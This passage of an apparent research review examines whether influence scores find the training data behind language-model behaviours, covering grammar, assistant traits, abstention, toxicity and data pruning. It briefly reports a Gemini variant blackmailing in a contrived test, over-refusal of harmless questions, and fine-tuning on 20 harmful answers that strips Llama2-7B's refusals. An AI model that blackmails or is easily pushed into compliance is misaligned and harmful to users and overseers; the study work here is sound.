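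The study covers 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, a benchmark called BLiMP provides pairs of nearly identical sentences, of which only one is grammatical, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The target measure is a smooth stand-in for this test. For a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and its ungrammatical partner $x^-$, it is

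$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model clearly prefers the grammatical sentence. Its gradient is largest for pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, so the scores favour sentences that support weak preferences.

The researchers trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, using different starting weights but the same data order. For each model and phenomenon, they scored every training sentence with EK-FAC. They divided each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's own gradient, so that unusual sentences with very large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

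They used 307 to 462 BLiMP pairs per phenomenon for scoring and kept the other 18,416 to measure the effect of removal. The scores should predict an effect on the pairs used for scoring, so an effect on new pairs shows that the selected sentences affect more than those particular examples. But BLiMP generates its sentences from templates, so the new pairs closely resemble the ones used for scoring.

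The researchers used a filter for each phenomenon to exclude direct evidence. Most filters use an automatic analysis of sentence structure. For reflexive pronouns whose subject contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", the filter matches sentences that have a reflexive and a subject with a relative clause inside it. The selected set consists of the 60,000 most influential sentences that do not match the filter, about 2.5% of the corpus. Even before filtering, direct evidence made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the 15 phenomena, and 34% for the remaining one.

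The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns covers only nouns that occur in BLiMP, so it lets through "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which follows the same rule with a different noun. Some of the "indirect" evidence is therefore direct evidence with other words, and the researchers did not check by hand how much.

### The effect of removing the sentences

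For each of the five models and 15 phenomena, the researchers retrained once without the selected set and once without 60,000 random sentences. The random sentences also did not match the filter, and they had similar lengths and word frequencies to the selected ones. Each new model had the same starting weights as the original and saw the remaining sentences in the same order. The random sets excluded the selected sentences, but this hardly inflates the selected set's advantage because that set is only 2.5% of the data.

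Removing the selected set lowered accuracy more than removing the random set in all 75 comparisons. The additional drop, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows eight of the phenomena.

| Example of the rule | All data | Without random set | Without selected set | Additional drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many (not *all*) lights darkening" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 4.4 |
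| "Carl cures those (not *that*) horses" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 |
| "The dress (not *dresses*) crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| "Only (not *Even*) Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (not *suffers*)" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 12.3 |
| Reflexive with a relative clause in its subject | 59.1% | 62.1% | 33.6% | 28.6 |
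| "It's herself who Karen criticized" (not *criticized Karen*) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |
| "Should I ever join?" (not *I should ever join*) | 31.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% | 29.3 |

Random removal raised accuracy by an average of about 0.2 points across the 15 phenomena, so nearly all of the total drop is selection advantage. For single phenomena, random removal moved accuracy by up to 5 points in either direction, which roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. The smallest advantages would be hard to trust from a single run.

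To test the overall result statistically, the researchers also averaged the additional loss over all phenomena for each starting point. All five averages were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen one time in 32, so $p$ is about 0.03, the lowest value possible with five averages. The test accounts for differences in starting weights and in the random sets, but not in data order, which was the same throughout.

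The very large drops need a different interpretation from the small ones. A model that knew nothing about a rule would choose correctly about half the time. After the removal, accuracy fell below 50% for five of the phenomena, and below 7% for two of them, so these models consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The removed sentences seem to have counteracted some other tendency in the data, perhaps a preference for more common word orders. The researchers note that, where a model had barely learned a rule, removal may only shift its preferences about BLiMP's templates.

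The effect was smaller but easier to interpret for rules that the original models had learned well. The seven phenomena with original accuracy above 85% had additional drops of 3.2 to 11.7 points. Across all 15 phenomena, lower original accuracy went with a larger drop (rank correlation −0.78). The rule for "only" and "ever" was an exception. The models did well on it at first and then lost about 40 points, so good accuracy can depend on a fairly small part of the data.

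The selected sentences were also specific to their phenomena. Removing a phenomenon's own selected set lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the set for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. This makes it unlikely that the selected sentences were just useful for language in general. The exceptions were mostly closely related rules. For example, the rule for agreement between "those" and a noun shared 38% of its selected sentences with the rule for the same agreement with an adjective in between, and removing either set lowered accuracy on the other rule by about 8 points.

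For five phenomena, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. This does not mean that indirect evidence is more valuable per sentence, because they chose the direct sentences at random but took the indirect ones from the top of the ranking. For agreement across a distracting noun, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the direct sentences they removed were also only 13% of those available.

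For two phenomena, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences. The additional drops were 5.4 and 1.9 points, compared with 8.6 and 3.2 when they removed 60,000. Removing a third as many sentences thus produced about 60% of the effect, as one would expect if the ranking puts the most useful sentences first.

Unlike the delay in induction heads, the loss of grammatical accuracy lasted. The researchers first measured each model at the point where the original had performed best on validation data, after 14 to 17 passes through the corpus. When they measured again after all 40 passes, the selected set still had the larger effect in all 75 comparisons, and the median additional drop was 12.4 points.

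The difference may have arisen because the Pythia models kept receiving new text, which contained as much repetition as the samples they had missed. The grammar models trained repeatedly on the same reduced corpus, so they never saw the removed sentences or new ones that could replace them.

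## Fine-tuned behaviours that persist after high-scoring examples are removed

Removing selected text had clear effects in pretraining, but in fine-tuning it has often worked no better than removing random text. Fine-tuning a language model into an assistant can produce behaviours the developers did not intend, such as a political slant or frequent use of bold type. An obvious remedy is to find the examples that cause the behaviour, remove them and fine-tune again.

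### Filtering an assistant's behaviours

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported trying this on seven behaviours of OLMo-3 7B. They started with the model after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the full fine-tuning dataset. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

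The researchers ranked the examples for each behaviour using the same four kinds of method as the risky-finance test: EK-FAC, activations, a probe and a language model as judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, fine-tuned again from the same starting point, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random. Only refusal of harmful requests clearly fell more after targeted removal than after random removal. Targeted removal often reduced the other behaviours less than random removal did.

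They also fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, to see which behaviours would appear without obviously relevant examples. Separately, they checked how much fine-tuning adds. The mid-trained model often drifts away from the question, so a behaviour can seem absent when the model has just failed to answer. To account for this, they started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only answers that would be usable from an assistant.

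| Behaviour | Targeted removal better than random? | Appears after training on code or reasoning alone? | Clear gap left once the mid-trained model stays on task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Telling users their feelings are valid | No | Yes, but less | Yes |
| Bold type and other formatting | No | Yes, but less | Yes |
| Presenting both sides | No | Yes | No |
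| Liberal lean | No | Yes | No |
| Siding with the Chinese Communist Party | No | Yes | No |
| Citing ethical frameworks | Only with the probe | Yes | No |

The probe's success with ethical frameworks is misleading. The model retrained without those documents scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so fine-tuning had largely failed to turn it into an assistant. Even the ordinary fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published OLMo-3 assistant. Any removal that makes the model a worse assistant will probably weaken several behaviours, whichever documents are removed.

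Rosser and Lee were most surprised that removing 2,500 training documents did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of all the training documents, or 50 of them, combine "valid" with a word like "feelings", and 1.2% contain the word "feeling".

This is puzzling only if the 2,500 included most of the 50, and Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 50 were included. They told the judge to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals such as compliance, deference and hedging, so it could have missed documents that simply contained the phrase. Removing all 300 or so documents with the word "feeling" would have been a more direct test.

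The experiments could also have missed a modest advantage of selected over random removal. If each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the difference between two rates near 50%, with 100 answers each, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Rosser and Lee also removed increasing numbers of documents in the judge's order for one behaviour, presenting both sides. The behaviour declined at about the same pace as with random removal, and the judge's order never did better. A large advantage is therefore unlikely in that case, but they didn't run this test for other behaviours or methods.

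For refusal, they also tried adding documents. The model trained only on coding problems did not refuse more than the mid-trained model. When they added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, the behaviour appeared, and it was stronger than in the model trained without the top 10%. The added documents were therefore sufficient to produce refusal. But the paper describes no run that added a random quarter, which would also have contained some refusals and much more ordinary conversation than the coding data.

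### The bold-formatting test

Bold type is the easiest of the seven behaviours to find in the data, because a pair of asterisks marks it. Rosser and Lee deleted all these markers from the training documents and fine-tuned again, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall. The deletion did not rely on a ranking, so inaccurate scores cannot explain this result.

A commenter on the post ran a quick replication with the help of an AI model and got a different result. Deleting the markers reduced bold type when done in the right part of the data, but not when done only in the coding examples. The commenter believed the original test had covered only the coding examples, but the post describes deleting the markers from all the training data.

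The commenter also could not reproduce the original starting rate of bold type. In the replication, the mid-trained model used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, where fine-tuning raised the rate to 96%. The commenter suggested that different test questions might explain the difference and warned that the replication might contain subtle errors. Until someone repeats the test with shared code and questions, the replication is weak evidence in either direction.

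### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

When targeted removal fails, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong examples or changed them in the wrong way. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the same examples in several ways.

They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on the 64,000 examples from the deletion test described earlier. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, which is declining to answer when nobody knows the answer or the question rests on a false premise. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples predicted to promote abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to reduce it most. In separate runs, they deleted one of these sets, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses, and they did the same with several random sets.

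Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, which did not reliably exceed those of changing the random sets and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not help, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. In several cases, changing a larger set moved abstention further in the wrong direction.

Keeping the instructions but rewriting the responses as refusals was much more effective. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions, including the Gemma3-4B result given earlier.

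| Model | Unmodified data | Random set rewritten | Set predicted to promote abstention rewritten | Set predicted to reduce abstention rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting each of the eight selected sets beat random rewriting, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The models also declined more questions they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, 77% of abstentions were correct with the unmodified data, 73% after random rewriting and 68% after rewriting the set predicted to reduce abstention.

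Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The next table shows their safety scores, averaged over the five benchmarks of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer. The selected set contains the examples predicted to promote refusal. The model trained on unmodified data scored 0.81.

| Change to the 1,600 examples | Random set | Selected set | Selection advantage | Intended direction |
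|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.02 | Down |
| Doubled weight | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 | Up |
| Responses rewritten as refusals | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | Up |
| Responses rewritten as compliance | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 | Down |

Doubling the weight of the selected examples, like deleting them, had slightly less of the intended effect than doing the same to random examples. Both kinds of rewriting had more of the intended effect on selected examples than on random ones, and these differences were larger. Rewriting the selected responses as compliance produced the largest change, lowering the average by 0.35. Rewriting random responses the same way lowered it by 0.26, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on the scores. Rewriting the set from the other end of the ranking gave an average of 0.55, the same as for the random set. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may again be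 noise.

Rewriting the selected set as refusals also lowered the XSTest score from 0.52 to 0.25, while rewriting a random set lowered it only to 0.50. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the model now refused harmless questions. But rewriting the selected set as compliance also gave a score of 0.25, so such refusals may not fully explain the drop.

### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found in *IF-GUIDE* that removal did little, but they got much better results after changing both the scores and the intervention. They wanted to stop language models from producing toxic text, such as insults and threats. They first trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document by its influence on toxic continuations. Then they removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch.

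Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. Coalson and colleagues reported no random control for this experiment, so some or all of the reduction in toxicity may have come from training on fewer documents, regardless of which ones were removed.

They noticed that many high-scoring documents owed their scores to common words and punctuation. To correct for this, they subtracted each text's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones. They also scored single tokens instead of whole documents. From the documents with the most and strongest high-scoring tokens, they selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all the tokens. Finally, they changed the training loss for a text $x$ with selected positions $T$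 to

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the unselected tokens. If $\lambda$ is 0, the model learns nothing from predicting the selected tokens, which amounts to removing them. If $\lambda$ is 1, training pushes the probability of those tokens down as strongly as it would normally push it up.

The table shows results for Pythia-410M. The toxicity measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

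| Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 20.8 |
| Replacing whole texts flagged by a toxicity classifier | 33% | 20.6 |
| Ignoring the selected tokens ($\lambda=0$) | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalising the selected tokens ($\lambda=1$) | 9% | 21.9 |

The penalty also worked in fine-tuning. When Coalson and colleagues trained finished models on up to 800 million more tokens with the penalty, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

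They did not report ignoring or penalising an equal number of random tokens. Ignoring a random 2% would probably change little, since Şahin and colleagues found that leaving out almost a third of all tokens at random barely affected copying. The effect of penalising random tokens is harder to predict. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With one neighbour on each side of a high-scoring token, 9% of prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 43% with no neighbours and 45% with two. When $\lambda$ was above 1, training became unstable and the models tended to repeat tokens endlessly.

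### Inaccurate scores

When selecting examples by influence score works no better than selecting them at random, the simplest explanation is that the scores picked the wrong examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this with examples whose effect they knew. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on 20 examples of harmful answers mixed with harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless data alone, so the 20 examples must have caused the increase.

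They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and identified the training example that each attribution method ranked as most influential. The table shows how often that example was one of the 20.

| Method | 20 harmful of 40 | 20 harmful of 80 | 20 harmful of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients without the Hessian | 95% | 29% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA (estimates the effect of the Hessian step by step) | 95% | 41% | 0.3% |
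| DataInf (uses a simplified inverse Hessian) | 93% | 53% | 7% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the last column, choosing at random would succeed 8% of the time, so all three influence methods did slightly or much worse than chance. Their results for Mistral-7B were less extreme, at 10% to 21%, while representation similarity reached 96%. The last column is the most relevant because harmful examples make up a small share of most real datasets.

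Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure, one of which is damping. With a damping constant $\lambda$, the inverse Hessian scales a direction with curvature $\mu$ by $1/(\mu+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\mu$ in nearly every direction, this factor is close to $1/\lambda$ throughout, and the Hessian no longer affects the ranking. The near-identical results for LiSSA and plain gradients fit this explanation. Another reason is that fine-tuning may stop at a point where the gradients are unstable.

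Their third reason is that changes in a model's parameters do not correspond to changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This argument is weaker, because an influence score includes only the part of the parameter change that affects the target measure.

Inaccurate scores best explain why removing documents failed in *IF-GUIDE*. In the same 160-million-parameter model, replacing whole documents flagged by a toxicity classifier lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 56% to 30%. Removing whole documents can therefore reduce toxicity considerably if the right ones are chosen. The classifier had an advantage, though, because Coalson and colleagues also used it to measure toxicity.

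This explanation is weaker for OLMo-3. In the risky-finance test, the judge found nearly all the relevant documents, but EK-FAC did not. Inaccurate EK-FAC scores alone therefore cannot explain why the judge and the probe also failed on most assistant behaviours. For the explanation to hold, all four methods must have missed the responsible documents. They may have done so for the feelings behaviour, given the judge's instructions, but this cannot explain the bold-formatting result.

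In the abstention experiments on OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which examples to rewrite. EK-FAC had the largest lasting effects, while most other methods, including TRAK and plain gradient products, stayed much closer to random selection. Ranking examples by the absolute value of their EK-FAC scores also worked well. Examples with the most positive and the most negative scores were both unusually likely to involve unanswerable questions. The scores therefore seem to have been better at finding relevant instructions than at predicting whether the original responses promoted or reduced abstention.

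### A signal spread over most of the data

A behaviour may also persist because almost every example contributes to it a little. The top-scoring 10% of examples then account for little more than a tenth of the total contribution, so removing them has little more effect than removing a random 10%, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

A similar problem arises when the data contains more evidence for a behaviour than is needed to produce it. Suppose a behaviour appears at a rate of $1-e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the total evidence for it in the training data. If the full dataset supplies $E=5$, the behaviour appears 99% of the time. If a quarter of the examples hold half of the evidence, removing them leaves $E=2.5$ and a rate of 92%. Removing a random quarter leaves $E=3.75$ and a rate of 98%. The selected examples hold twice their share of the evidence, but their selection advantage is only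 6 points, which a test with 100 questions could easily miss. Real behaviours can be at least this redundant. In the career-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues, a random 5% of the data produced as much misalignment as all of it.

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can remove more and more of the data. If the evidence is redundant, the behaviour stays strong at first and then falls, and it should fall earlier when the examples with the most evidence are removed first. If the evidence is evenly spread, the order of removal makes no difference. In the both-sides experiment, removing examples in the judge's order and in random order gave similar declines. This fits an even spread, but it would also happen if the judge's ranking contained no information.

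Developers often fine-tune a model on responses written by another model, called the teacher, and this can spread a signal across the training data. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned this way, with no later training. The post attributes two of the model's unwanted traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to a surprising transfer from the teacher. If all of a teacher's responses carry traces of its traits, removing the responses that visibly show a trait leaves most of those traces in place.

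### Behaviour already present before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may bring out a behaviour that the model learned earlier. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of the behaviours they studied belong to an assistant character that OLMo-3 picked up in mid-training. That stage used 100 billion tokens, including a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and some of this text came from an earlier dataset that was reused for fine-tuning. If almost any example of helpful conversation brings out the whole character, no small set of documents is responsible for one part of it.

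The coding-only runs fit this explanation, but they also fit a signal spread across all the data. The on-task check distinguishes the two better because it involves no further training. For four behaviours, most or all of the difference between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models disappeared once the mid-trained model stayed on task, so fine-tuning had probably taught little that was specific to those behaviours.

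In another test, Rosser and Lee took answers from the published OLMo-3 assistant, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared and let each model continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours, except refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They conclude that these two were learned in fine-tuning. Yet targeted removal reduced only refusal. The failure to reduce validation of feelings must therefore have another cause, such as a signal spread across many documents or relevant documents that the rankings missed.

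The most direct test is to start from a model that has not yet learned the behaviour. Rosser and Lee repeated the document removal for two behaviours, starting from a version of OLMo-3 from before mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Targeted removal then worked somewhat better, especially for feelings when they removed 10%. This partly supports the explanation, but models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants, and the longer fine-tuning may have affected the results.

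The grammar experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Removing 2.5% of the sentences in those experiments had a clear selection advantage, while removing 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples had none for abstention. The grammar models started from random weights and had no other source for the rules, whereas the fine-tuned models had already been trained on a very large amount of text. The two studies also differ in model size, behaviour and number of passes over the data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

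If a model already has a behaviour, removing fine-tuning examples can at most stop it from growing stronger. Training against the behaviour can still weaken it, as the toxicity penalty did in finished models.

### The wrong unit of text

A document of several thousand tokens may contain only one relevant sentence. The document's score sums the effects of all its tokens, so the rest of the text can hide that sentence's effect. Removing the document also removes everything else the model would learn from it, which adds to the effect of simply having less training data. This may have been a problem in the OLMo-3 experiments, where examples could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

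Ignoring 2% of the tokens roughly halved the toxicity measure in *IF-GUIDE*, while removing 10% of the documents had hardly any effect. But the two experiments also differed in model size and in how the scores treated harmless text. The classifier's success on whole texts also suggests that better selection accounts for much of the gain. To isolate the effect of choosing tokens rather than documents, an experimenter could use the same token scores in two runs, ignoring the highest-scoring tokens in one and the documents with the highest total scores in the other. Each run would need a random control that ignores the same number of tokens.

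The bold-formatting test is evidence against this explanation for that behaviour, because deleting the asterisks changes exactly the relevant tokens and nothing else in each document. If the original result is correct, choosing a smaller unit would not have helped.

### An intervention too weak to show an effect

Even well-chosen examples may have too small an effect to measure. Doubling the weight of 1,600 examples out of 64,000 is like adding only about three examples to each batch of 128. But if small effects were the only problem, larger weights and larger sets should have produced growing effects in the right direction. Luo and colleagues found no such pattern, and Rosser and Lee removed up to a quarter of their data with little success.

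Rewriting and penalties are stronger, but they also do something different. To a first approximation, the influence formula predicts these changes in the target measure $f$ when an experimenter alters one example $z$ out of $n$:

| Change | Predicted change in $f$ |
|---|---|
| Deleting $z$ | $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$ |
| Doubling its weight | $+\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$ |
| Penalising it with strength $\lambda$ | $-(1+\lambda)\,\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$ |
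| Rewriting it as $\tilde z$ | $\big(\mathcal{I}_f(\tilde z)-\mathcal{I}_f(z)\big)/n$ |

Rewriting a response can have a large effect even if the original example had none, because the new response has its own influence. When Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to encourage abstention and recalculated the scores, the scores rose sharply, and examples that had been predicted to reduce abstention were now predicted to promote it. Rewriting therefore shows that the ranking found instructions where a new response makes a big difference, but not that the original responses caused the model's behaviour. Luo and colleagues caution against treating it as a test of the original prediction.

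Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* uses a similar pair of interventions on preference data, where each example has an accepted and a rejected response. The experimenters remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples in one run and swap their two labels in another. Swapping trains the model on the reversed preference, so a larger effect from swapping than from removal would not by itself show that the original labels had caused the behaviour.

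A penalty with $\lambda=1$ should have twice the effect of ignoring the same tokens. In Pythia-410M, ignoring the selected tokens lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by 32 percentage points, and penalising them lowered it by 49. Both interventions used the same selection method, so the additional 17 points came from the stronger intervention. Ignoring the tokens was enough to achieve most of the reduction, so weak intervention was not the main obstacle in this case.

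The penalty also changed how the model worked. Coalson and colleagues measured how the internal activity of a billion-parameter model differed, on average, between toxic and harmless prompts. Adding this difference to the ordinary model's activity made its output more toxic. In the penalised model, adding it had no effect, but subtracting it made almost every output toxic. The penalised model had apparently learned to suppress toxic text, which a model that had never seen the selected tokens would have had no reason to do.

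## Pruning and upweighting data to improve overall performance

When the aim is to improve a model overall or reduce the compute it needs, rather than to change one specific behaviour, comparing with random selection shows whether the scores were worth computing.

### The pruning curve

A pruning curve plots a model's performance against the fraction of the data kept. To draw one, the experimenter ranks the examples and trains a new model on the top 10%, another on the top 20%, and so on. Random subsets of the same sizes give a second curve, which is the reference line because less data usually makes a model worse, whichever examples are missing.

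The vertical gap between the curves is the selection advantage at each size. The curves meet at 100%, where every method selects the same data. The horizontal gap shows how much more random data would be needed to match the selected set's performance. If the loss after training on $k$ random examples is $E + Bk^{-0.3}$, doubling $k$ lowers the second term by 19%, so a selected set that lowers it by 19% matches a random set twice its size. Where the random curve is nearly flat, matching even a small gain in performance can take much more random data.

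The shape of the curve also depends on whether each model trains for the same number of passes over its data or the same number of steps. With the same number of steps, a model given a tenth of the data trains on each example ten times as often, so pruning amounts to upweighting the examples that remain.

### Why the highest scorers can make a poor dataset

Influence scores rate each example separately, but the value of an example depends on what else is in the training set. Suppose a test covers ten topics, and the loss on each topic is $1/(1+m)$ after training on $m$ of its examples. A hundred examples spread evenly over the topics lower the total loss from 10 to 0.91. If the examples of one topic score slightly higher than the rest, the top hundred may all come from that topic, and the total loss falls only to 9.01. The first example lowers the loss on its topic by 0.5 and the hundredth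 by 0.0001, but scores computed before training don't reflect this difference.

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) reports this loss of variety in a system that selects text while a language model trains. Fan and Jaggi limited the system to a pool of 10 billion tokens and trained the model for 33.6 billion. When the system relied heavily on old scores, it kept selecting from a narrow set of documents, and the model began to overfit after about 20 billion tokens. Relying more on recent scores prevented this.

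Training on more of the pool seems to help only if the added documents teach the model something it has not just learned. When Fan and Jaggi penalised documents for each previous use, the system used 80% of the pool, but the model did no better on the target tasks. Penalising documents whose gradients resembled the model's recent updates raised the share used by only about 10 percentage points, but it improved both performance on the target tasks and the prediction of general web text.

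*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps some variety by sampling examples with probabilities that rise with their scores, so lower-ranked text can still be selected.

The highest-scoring examples can also come disproportionately from one class of data. Fan and Jaggi trained a model on text in six languages, half of it Chinese, and scored the text against benchmark questions spread evenly across the languages. In one run, about 80% of the selected text was Chinese. The model kept improving in Chinese but got much worse in the other five languages.

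A score that favours difficult examples can also favour mislabelled ones, because a model predicts incorrect labels poorly. Ranking examples by their influence on a separate test set should move mislabelled ones down, but it won't if the test set contains the same kind of labelling error.

### Early tests against random selection

Kocijan and Bowman (2020) reported a case in which selecting training data by influence failed. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They scored every training pair by its influence on the loss for MNLI, a similar dataset, and trained new models on the best-ranked 25%, 50% and 75%. They did the same with the worst-ranked pairs, pairs from the middle of the ranking, and random pairs.

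The best-ranked and worst-ranked subsets both did much worse than random ones, even on the MNLI data used for scoring. Middle-ranked pairs matched random ones or did slightly better, and no subset beat the full dataset. Retuning the training settings hardly helped.

These results show that the scores were not mere noise, because noise would have produced subsets about as good as random ones. Perhaps both ends of the ranking contained unusual pairs with large gradients, while the middle contained the ordinary pairs most useful for training. This is still a guess, because Kocijan and Bowman looked through the subsets and found no obvious pattern.

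Simpler models gave better results. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven ways of valuing training examples in *OpenDataVal*, mostly using logistic regressions trained on 1,000 examples. They gave a fifth of the examples wrong labels and repeated each experiment 50 times. In the point-removal test, they removed the highest-valued examples first and retrained as they went. A good method makes accuracy fall faster than random removal does. In the point-addition test, they added the lowest-valued examples first, so a good method keeps accuracy low for longer.

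Influence scores, estimated by training 1,000 models, beat random ordering on both tests but were no better than random at identifying mislabelled examples. Another method, Data-OOB, was the best at finding mislabelled examples, but removing its highest-valued examples often hurt performance less than removing random ones. A method that is good at finding examples to discard is therefore not necessarily good at finding examples to keep, and a pruning curve from one end of a ranking is weak evidence about the other end.

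### Random subsets redrawn during training

A fixed subset permanently excludes the rest of the data, however well it is chosen. In *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning*, Raju, Daruwalla and Lipasti (2021) drew a new random subset every ten passes. They compared this with fixed subsets of CIFAR-10 images chosen by how often a model forgot each image or how large the model's errors on it were early in training. These scores measure difficulty rather than influence on a test set.

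All the methods did about equally well when they discarded less than half of the images. With 80% discarded, the fixed subsets did far worse than redrawn random subsets, which lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. Computing the fixed scores also nearly doubled the total running time.

Raju and colleagues attribute this to the many images that matter only at some stages of training, and those stages vary between runs. They tested this by keeping the images that their adaptive method had nearly always selected, about 15% of the data, and adding another 15% chosen in one of two ways. Accuracy was 89.5% when the added images were a fixed set of high-scoring ones and 92.5% when they were redrawn at random. The adaptive method itself reached 93.3%.

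*Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a larger scale, drawing a new random subset for every pass. It compared this method with 22 pruning methods and eight methods that create small synthetic datasets. On ImageNet, with 10% of the images per pass, this method reached 66% accuracy, 11 points above the next best method and 3.5 points below training on the full dataset. With 1% per pass, it reached 47%, while the best competitor reached 18%. Many of the competing methods first had to train another model to score the images, which took about 250 minutes. Training on the selected images then took 40 minutes with 1% of the images and 400 minutes with 10%.

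This comparison matches the number of training steps but not the number of different examples. If the subsets don't overlap until every image has been used, 200 passes at 10% cover the whole dataset 20 times. Okanovic and colleagues point out that this is the same as stopping ordinary training early, provided that the learning rate falls faster to suit the shorter run. Their result is a strong argument against using fixed subsets to save training time. It does not show that the scores failed to identify useful examples, which would require a comparison with fixed random subsets of the same size.

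### Counting the cost of scoring

Scoring can take more computation than the training it is meant to improve. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Computing the gradient of a candidate text takes as many operations per token as training on it. If a scoring model has $N_s$ parameters and the developer keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the pool for a single pass, then

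$$\frac{\text{scoring cost}}{\text{training cost}} = \frac{N_s}{\rho N}$$

If the model scores its own training data and the developer keeps a quarter of it, scoring takes four times as much computation as training. A model trained on the selected data then has to match one trained on random data with five times the training computation. If the scoring model is a tenth of the size, that factor falls to 1.4.

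In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) ran fine-tuning experiments that counted the compute used to select data as well as to train on it. They found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed amount of compute, and that methods requiring less compute did better. Selection by gradients was worthwhile only if the trained model was about ten times as large as the scoring model, and selection by perplexity only if it was about five times as large.

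In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used TRAK to estimate how each of 217 million stretches of web text would affect a model's loss on three tasks. They computed the scores with small models of 125 million parameters, then trained larger models on the text with the best scores and evaluated them on 15 other benchmarks.

| Model and data | Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, random text | 36.3% |
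| 1.3 billion parameters, text selected by DsDm | 38.3% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, random text, twice the computation | 38.3% |

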